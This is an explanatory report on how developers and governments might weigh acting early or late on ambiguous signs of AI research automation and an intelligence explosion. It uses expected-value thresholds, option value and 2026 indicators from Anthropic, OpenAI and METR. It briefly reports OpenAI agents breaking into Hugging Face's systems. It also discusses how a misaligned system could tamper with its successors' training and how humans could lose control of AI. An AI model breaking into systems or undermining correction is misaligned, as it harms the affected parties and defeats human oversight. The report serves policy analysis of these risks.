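# Deciding how to act on ambiguous signs of self-accelerating AI progress

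## What is the decision, and why are the signs ambiguous?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already depend on it. Their models write most of the code and help run experiments and track down faults. If each generation of systems is better at this work than the last, each can help build a more capable successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about in the 1960s.

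Nobody knows how the loop will affect the pace of progress. It may add only a modest boost, or it may lead to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI progress becomes self-accelerating, though writers place its start at different points. A takeoff could bring medical and scientific advances forward by years, but it could also leave people too little time to find and fix dangerous behaviour in systems more capable than themselves. Developers, governments and researchers can prepare for a takeoff, try to slow it or ignore it, and they have to choose while the evidence is still consistent with more than one outcome.

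### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent account of the mechanism. Its 22 authors include academics and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software (algorithms, training data, more efficient use of existing chips) because a company can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

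The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, so computing power, or "compute", sets the size of the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day, and dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers at today's running costs, which no company has yet.

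This larger AI workforce then finds software improvements that let the same chips run more copies or make each copy a better researcher. The next round starts with more research capacity, even though nobody has hired anyone or bought a chip. Older technologies had loops too, since better chips run better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the design work, so faster tools sped up only part of it. AI could take over a larger share of the work than those tools did.

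Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that slow the loop. The first is diminishing returns. As a field uses up its easy ideas, it needs more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate, as happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work.

The second is compute and data. Testing ideas requires chips. The limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This is harder in biology, where finding out whether an attempt succeeded may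 require laboratory work.

The third friction is tasks that resist automation. If people must do a fifth of the work at the old speed, the whole can never go more than five times as fast, however quick the rest becomes. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the constraint once the company's Claude models were writing so much of it. The fourth friction is the time training takes. A large training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it, though developers can keep improving a model after its main run.

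The returns to research effort, or r, measure how much progress extra research effort produces as new ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort doubles and then stays at that level. Progress speeds up at first, then returns to its old pace as ideas get harder to find, and r is the number of times software quality doubles before it does. Now suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce produces more than one doubling of quality, so progress accelerates. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, it slows. This definition leaves out limits on compute and data. Estimates of r so far are mostly above 1, but they are uncertain and disputed.

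Even a loop that does speed up is hard to recognise at first. Chan and colleagues work through a case with r near 1.4, in which software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Compared with a path that keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the accelerating path is less than 20% ahead after eight months, but ahead by a factor of more than 30 after seventeen. An index with an error of 20% would not reveal the difference for most of the first year. This case also begins from full automation, which nobody has reached.

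### The signs in late 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic sketched three possible futures, as summarised by The Decoder. In the first, the trend stalls; in the second, efficiency gains continue under human direction; and in the third, AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. The first two both count as "no takeoff", but the second is hard to tell from the third because many of their early signs are the same.

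Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. That is a large change in how people work, but code is an input to research, so more of it need not mean proportionally more progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, started from another Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code merged per day over the 2021–2024 level. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

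Anthropic's September index measures AI's role in research more directly. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, up from under 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5. Grading error alone probably doesn't explain so steep a rise, but the evidence for the exact figure is weak because Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model.

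OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers.

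Two measures track what models can do, regardless of who built them. The first, METR's time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. Chan and colleagues put its doubling time at about seven months at first and about three months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding of a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. So the measure that would most directly show a shortening doubling time has become hard to read.

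The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Since then it has climbed at a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year. This history is a warning that a trend can speed up after a change of method and then hold steady at the new rate.

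The newest evidence, in the last row of the table, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

| Sign | Latest value | Measured by | If a takeoff is beginning | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | Anthropic | Nears 100%, and AI takes over review too | Nears 100%, while human review sets the pace |
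| Research work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude as grader | Keeps climbing, and some work needs no human | Levels off, or climbs while models improve no faster |
| "Research intern" | Reached, September 2026 | OpenAI | Tasks lengthen and interventions die out | Tasks lengthen but people still steer |
| Task time horizon | At least 16 hours; doubling in about 3 months since 2024 | METR | Doubling time keeps shrinking | Doubling time holds or lengthens |
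| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year since 2024 | Epoch AI | More points each year | The same or fewer points each year |
| Pace of improvement of Anthropic's models | About twice the earlier pace, October 2026 | METR | The multiple keeps rising | The multiple settles or falls back |

### What a doubled pace can and cannot settle

METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from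 AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

This is the strongest sign in the table, since outsiders produced it and it directly concerns the pace of progress, but it is also fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. It also depends heavily on the unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration obvious but grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. This partly explains how the public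 index can look steady while Anthropic's internal one bends upwards.

METR gives reasons why its figure could be too high or too low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it. But further automation could accelerate progress again, making the estimate too low. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has little confidence in that conclusion. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold.

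Outsiders can do little to narrow this down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for those who saw it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable, and it means that the case for withholding evidence of acceleration from the people who would have to act on it grows as that evidence gets better.

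If the figure of two is exactly right, it would be very hard to maintain that automating AI research has no effect on progress, but the figure wouldn't show whether that effect feeds on itself. The rate of progress could double because of a one-off gain from good assistants, after which it would stay constant at the new level as it did after 2024, or because a takeoff is in its first stage. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's assessment, judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it.

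### The evidence dilemma and the decision

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this position the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report applies the term to the risks of general-purpose AI as a whole. Self-accelerating progress is an especially hard case because the acceleration that observers are waiting to confirm would also shorten the time left to respond.

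Anthropic's risk reporting shows that even careful people with the same private data can be unsure whether AI progress has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

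The practical question is what to do at a given level of uncertainty, not just whether to act. Chan and colleagues propose a wide range of responses. Governments could require companies to report standard indicators of automation, place independent auditors inside those companies, set safety conditions for further development, build the means to pause particular research workloads in data centres, or write emergency plans. Developers can slow or stop their own training, as OpenAI did for some of its models in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Researchers can change what they work on and what they tell the public.

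The decision is which responses to commit to, who should make each commitment, and how probable a takeoff must be before they do. Each response has an action threshold, p*, which is the probability of takeoff above which the response has a higher expected value than doing nothing. A reporting rule has few drawbacks and remains useful if no takeoff comes, so a low probability may justify it. A long halt to frontier training gives up real benefits and may only move the lead to a competitor, so it requires a higher probability unless it could prevent enough harm to outweigh those drawbacks.

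## What does it cost to act too early, and what does it cost to act too late?

A decision-maker faces four possible outcomes, depending on whether they act and whether a takeoff follows. The table gives each outcome an illustrative loss in arbitrary units, assuming that a response causes a loss of 10 and fully prevents a harm of 100.

| | A takeoff follows | No takeoff follows |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | No harm, but the response costs 10 | False alarm: 10 |
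| Do not act | Full harm: 100 | No loss: 0 |

Acting too late can be slightly worse than doing nothing, because the actor bears the burden of the response and still suffers the harm, for a total loss of 110.

### The action threshold

Let c be the net cost of acting when no takeoff follows, and b the net benefit of acting when one does. Here c is 10, and b is 90, the difference between losing 100 and losing 10. If p is the probability of takeoff, acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. On average it beats doing nothing when

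p × b > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to p > c / (b + c). The action threshold is therefore

p* = c / (b + c)

With c = 10 and b = 90, the threshold p* is 10%. It depends only on the ratio of c to b, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it.

Suppose an observer starts with a 2% chance that a takeoff is beginning, or odds of 1 to 49. The 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a takeoff is beginning than if it is not. Reaching the threshold therefore takes a ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4. A sign that appears in 55% of cases where a takeoff is beginning and 10% of cases where it is not would be just enough. Two weaker signs with ratios of about 2.3 each would come close if they were independent, but many of the signs of late 2026 come from the same models at the same company, so multiplying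 their ratios would overstate the evidence.

b is harder to judge than c because a takeoff can go well or badly. It averages the gain from preventing a disaster, if the halted takeoff was dangerous, with the loss from postponing the benefits, if it was safe. The formula also leaves out the option to wait for better evidence.

### What a false alarm costs

Acting early most obviously delays benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cure. But most of this loss belongs in the takeoff column of the table. In a false alarm, where no takeoff follows, acting early postpones only the benefits of ordinary AI progress, such as some extra growth and faster medical research. The deaths Bostrom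 cites therefore mainly reduce b and add little to c.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the actor slows down. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that companies whose automated research crosses a danger threshold should move chips and staff to deploying existing models or to safety work. A false alarm would then do less harm than if the company had left those resources idle.

Pausing too early can also give the lead to less careful rivals. Bostrom warns that a pause may push research underground, towards less cooperative states, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. A leading developer that slows down alone avoids much of this, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so the developer could gain only about that much time. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk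 of militarisation. A tightly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue, which would also make it the hardest to end if it proved a mistake.

Rules can be bad from the start, too. Companies may spend effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real danger, and a measure that politicians introduce as temporary may stay. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it: each time a pause is due to end, the people in charge extend it because they prefer a little more safety now to benefits later. Enforcing a long pause would also require powers of surveillance and control that a government could abuse. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress afterward could be more abrupt than without one.

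Pausing too early can also damage credibility, because people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Critics similarly blamed the planners of the 1976 American swine flu vaccination programme when no epidemic came. Even unheeded warnings can damage credibility if no catastrophe follows.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Most result from bad design or weak enforcement, which would also spoil a well-timed pause. Lost credibility is the risk that depends most directly on timing. Bostrom also grants that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

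### What late action costs

A fast takeoff leaves society less time to adapt, especially where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. The outlook is better for cybersecurity because attack and defence are both largely digital and could keep pace with each other.

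People who act late may also lack the skills they need. As AI takes over research, human staff lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to correct them. A misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) could then tamper with the training of its successors, making each generation harder to correct. Chan and colleagues say that, in the worst case, losing control could lead to human extinction.

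Checks on power could fail in a similar way, because they work only while nobody can vastly outthink everybody else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to threaten or attack first.

A delayed response might never come. Economic models of catastrophic risk often predict that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer and recognise the danger, so the risk rises for a while and then falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) extends this to an economy run by AI systems. The same pattern should hold if people can still correct the systems' goals. But if the goals become fixed before anyone recognises the danger, the systems may underestimate it and the safety spending may never happen.

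Acting too late can lead to poor regulation, just as acting too early can, and the rules may be worse if legislators are frightened and in a hurry. IFP expects that if serious harms begin to appear, public pressure could produce hasty or even draconian measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also prevent people from using AI to solve other problems.

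None of these harms is certain to follow from a takeoff. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that experiments and supply chains may hold back new technology. AI could also speed up safety research, and capabilities may spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. To the extent that these things happen, the 100 in the table is too high.

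### Models that price the trade-off

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone, and calculates the highest chance of extinction at which the AI is still worth adopting.

His cutoff is the action threshold for a permanent ban, with p as the probability of catastrophe instead of takeoff. Here c is the extra welfare that the ban prevents if the AI would have been safe, and b is the ordinary lives that it saves if the AI would have killed everyone.

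The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists express this as a number, γ, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
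| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of death, because there is a limit to how much better off it can make anyone. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain more years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones also tries a version in which the danger accumulates for as long as the AI runs. If γ is 1 and the risk is 1% a year, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and has a one in three chance of ending humanity. At 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody today can tell which is closer to the truth. So the model is much more useful for identifying the assumptions that matter than for deciding whether to stop. Its extensions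 also call for caution. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) applied the model to pauses, but a coding error, disclosed in a correction in August 2025, had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Bostrom reaches far higher numbers because he assumes far longer lives. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 more if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the formula, a permanent ban has a b of 40 years and a c of 1,360, and 1,360 / 1,400 is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would drop to 33%.

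Most real choices are about when to launch, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes 50%. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delays are 9.4 and 3.9 years, respectively. If research removes only 1% a year, he recommends launching at once at either level of initial risk, because waiting gains too little safety. These results weight benefits equally whenever they arrive. With a discount rate of 3% a year, many of the delays get longer, because the distant years of life that superintelligence would add count for less.

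He then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, this research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, and then slows down. For initial risks of 20% to 50%, the best pause usually lasts between about four months and 1.3 years, and it comes after the system exists. Before that point, it is often best to go faster.

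For someone watching the signs of late 2026, this is a reason to prepare for a possible halt later rather than begin a long one now. But the model assumes that the finished system doesn't change while people study it. In a takeoff, AI systems would already be building their successors, so a pause would mean stopping that work at every company with a comparable system. A government that had not prepared would struggle to arrange this within a few months.

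Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for another paper. A reply that appears to be his, in the comments under the online version, adds that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. The choice matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against other threats to humanity as a whole. It still finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

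Even for people alive today, the 97% figure is hard to accept. The calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, and few would agree to let that many die in exchange for long lives for the rest. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his model and says the cutoffs could be lower if extinction is treated as worse than an equal number of separate deaths.

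A permanent ban gives up the most of any response, and in both of these models the threshold for it is high when AI would greatly extend life. Measures that give up less need a different calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

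Jones's baseline has a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of which society could remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. Both figures leave out future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the combinations of assumptions he tries. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that minimum at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and Jones says the right amount is far above current spending.

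### Is late action always worse?

In the first table, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed takeoff costs 100, but acting late is the worse mistake only if acting early would have prevented most of the harm. When a response costs the same whether or not a takeoff follows, b + c is the harm the response prevents on average, and p* is its cost divided by that harm. The next table changes the example one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

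| Response | c | b | p* | Likelihood ratio needed from a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents all of the harm | 10 | 90 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Prevents half of it | 10 | 40 | 20% | 12 |
| Prevents a fifth of it | 10 | 10 | 50% | 49 |
| Has a one in four chance of adding 50 to the harm, and otherwise prevents all of it | 10 | 52.5 | 16% | 9.3 |
| Prevents all of it, but a false alarm discredits later warnings | 19 | 90 | 17% | 10 |
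| Costs 0.1 and prevents a tenth of it | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% | None, since 2% is enough |

The fourth row covers a response that might raise the risk, for example by handing the lead to a reckless rival. A one in four chance of this nearly doubles the evidence required. If the response is as likely to add 100 to the harm as to remove 100, it prevents nothing on average, and no evidence of a takeoff could justify it. In the fifth row, a false alarm makes it harder to respond to a real takeoff later. The extra 9 is an assumed 20% chance of a later takeoff, times an assumed 50% chance that people then ignore the warning, times the benefit of 90 that would be lost.

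A government that believes a takeoff would be catastrophic can still be right to reject a measure that would do almost nothing to prevent it. In Jones's spending model, the best amount to spend is nothing if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk (this figure follows from his equation and baseline values).

Acting late is a poor choice because a response usually prevents less harm as a takeoff advances, even though the evidence gets stronger. If 10% confidence is enough to justify a response that would prevent all of the harm, the same response requires 50% confidence once it can prevent only a fifth. Once it can prevent less than a tenth, it does more harm than it prevents, even if the takeoff is certain.

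For some responses, though, effectiveness rises before it falls. Bostrom's argument about studying the finished system implies that a six-month pause could achieve more shortly before deployment than years earlier. Auditors and reporting rules, by contrast, must be in place before they can reveal anything. IFP's criteria for near-term policies include low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. For instance, it recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. If the benefits of such a measure exceed its costs even without a takeoff, c is negative and the measure is justified without evidence that a takeoff is coming.

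At the other extreme, b could be so large that p* is close to zero. If a takeoff threatened everyone alive and all future generations, b might be billions of times c, and even a very faint sign would seem to justify a drastic response. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If the promise is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is true makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile, so anyone who reasons this way will give in to whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

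One reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those are opinions and could be badly wrong, but people routinely insure against much less likely events. A second reply is that the case for spending on safety doesn't require b to be astronomically large. Jones gets his figures by counting only people alive today and valuing their lives as American agencies already do.

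The objection does have force against drastic responses, because they can put the long-term future at stake too, so larger stakes can raise c along with b. In Jones's first model, for example, if AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, doing so can push the acceptable risk above 90%, since future people would live longer as well.

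If a worldwide halt had a 1% chance of causing a loss as large as the one it was meant to prevent, perhaps by becoming a permanent ban or leading to a lasting dictatorship, then c would be at least 1% of b. In that case p* could never fall below about 1%, however large b became.

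## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

The action threshold p* comes from comparing acting now with never acting. Most actors can also wait a few months, look at the new evidence and then decide. Someone who puts the chance of a takeoff at 15% is above the 10% threshold in the running example, but may still do better by waiting.

### Where the value of waiting comes from

The theory of when to wait for better evidence began in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible choices, such as building on wild land.

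Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A planner can develop the land now, or leave it wild and choose again later, after learning what it is worth in either state. Let D be the later benefit of developed land, W the later benefit of wild land, and E the average over possible outcomes. A planner who settles the whole plan today expects a later benefit of max(E[D], E[W]), the larger of the two averages. A planner who leaves the land wild and chooses later expects E[max(D, W)], because she can take the larger benefit in each case. The second amount is never smaller than the first, and the difference between them is the option value.

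Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two models are formally equivalent. In their example, a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for good, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now yields an average profit of 600, so by the usual rule the firm should build. But if it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, and that option is worth about 773 today. Waiting is therefore better by 173, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

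The OECD lists three conditions for waiting for better evidence to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher adds that waiting can be valuable even to someone who isn't averse to risk. It is worthless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if they will learn it too late to change course.

### Both choices can be irreversible

When a takeoff may be starting, it is unclear whether building a more capable system or pausing would be harder to reverse. Once rivals have copied a new system's methods, nobody can take them back. On that basis, option value favours pausing, because developers could still build the system later. But a pause can also remove options, since a lost lead, an entrenched ban or a loss of public trust may be just as hard to reverse.

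*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes the same conflict in climate policy. A power company can't recover what it spends on cleaner equipment if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and damaged ecosystems may never recover, which are reasons to act early. Pindyck cites a result by the economist Charles Kolstad that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if a policy has no unrecoverable cost, but that uncertainty can push the best policy either way if some of the cost is unrecoverable. So whether the wish to keep options open counts for or against a pause depends on which options would close, and how soon.

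In Pindyck's basic model, greater uncertainty about future damage is a reason to wait longer before adopting a policy to cut emissions. But the damage in that model builds up smoothly, and the policy still cuts emissions however late society adopts it. An AI takeoff may have a point after which the response no longer works, so his result doesn't apply directly.

Pausing can also slow down learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, in which dangers become clearer as time passes, from learning by doing, in which a developer scales up a technology and finds out what it does. A full pause leaves only learning by waiting. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal and caused no significant harm. But they wrote this in June 2026,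 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a precaution can be reasonable at the time even if the feared harm never comes.

### A rule for one period of waiting

Suppose an actor can wait once, for six months say, and will respond at the end unless new evidence has exposed a false alarm. As before, p is the probability of a takeoff, b the net benefit of responding if one comes, and c the net cost if none does. The wait adds two more numbers:

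- s is the chance that, if no takeoff is coming, evidence exposes the false alarm in the meantime.
- h is the chance that, if a takeoff is coming, the response comes too late.

Acting now gains, on average,

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Waiting gains

p × (1 − h) × b − (1 − p) × (1 − s) × c

because the actor misses the benefit if the response comes too late but avoids the cost if evidence exposes the false alarm. Subtracting one from the other, waiting is better when

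(1 − p) × s × c > p × h × b

The left side is the average saving from not responding to a false alarm, and the right side is the average loss from responding too late.

If p = 15%, c = 10, b = 90 and s = 30%, the left side is 0.85 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.55. When h is 10%, the right side is 0.15 × 0.1 × 90 = 1.35, so waiting is better. When h is 20%, the right side is 2.70, so acting is better. The answer changes when h is just under 19%.

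The rule can also be written as a new threshold. Acting now beats waiting when

p / (1 − p) > (c / b) × (s / h)

Here c / b is the old threshold expressed as odds, 1 to 9 in the example, and the option to wait multiplies those odds by s / h. With h at 10%, the odds become 1 to 3, so the actor should respond now only if p is above 25%. With h at 20%, they become 1 to 6, which lowers the threshold to about 14%. If h is larger than s, any actor whose p is above p* should respond now.

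This very simple model favors waiting because it assumes that evidence never leads the actor to dismiss a real takeoff. As Chan and colleagues' example showed, early acceleration is hard to tell from steady progress, so six months of data could easily look reassuring in the middle of a takeoff. If the actor has a 10% chance of dismissing a real takeoff that they could still have caught, the overall chance of missing a real takeoff rises from 10% to 19%, which is just enough to change the answer from waiting to acting.

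The value of s could also be much too high, since new data may not settle the dispute. If s is only 5%, the left side of the rule falls to about 0.4, and it is better to act even with h at 10%. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore be able to name the evidence they expect and roughly when it will arrive. If they can't, s is close to zero and waiting achieves little.

If six months of scrutiny don't show that the alarm is false, it is more likely to be real, so in the example p rises from 15% to about 20%. The actor then faces the choice again with this higher p. A second wait is worthwhile if h is still 10%, but not if h has risen to 20%.

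### Why acceleration shortens the wait

During a takeoff, each month of waiting uses up more of the remaining progress than the month before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario that takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Capability rises slowly for a year, and half of the total gain comes in the last three months. Those three months also contain three quarters of the total hazard, Gan's measure of the danger that people permanently lose control of AI, while his equations imply that the first three contain about 1%. So a three-month wait does very little harm at the start, but the same wait beginning in month 15 could make the response too late to be useful.

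Gan takes his main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are not estimates. One input is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, far above the median answers in surveys of AI researchers. But the pattern doesn't depend on that figure, because if danger grows with capability and capability accelerates, most of the danger comes late and within a short time.

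Work on climate policy reaches a similar conclusion. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly (high s, low h), while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action (low s, high h).

Responses that take longer to prepare have to start earlier. In Gan's scenario, the danger at full speed passes his proposed ceiling, a little under 5% a month, in month 13. A measure that takes a week to carry out could wait until shortly before then, but one that needs a year of hiring, drafting and testing has to start in about the first month, when there is almost no evidence to go on.

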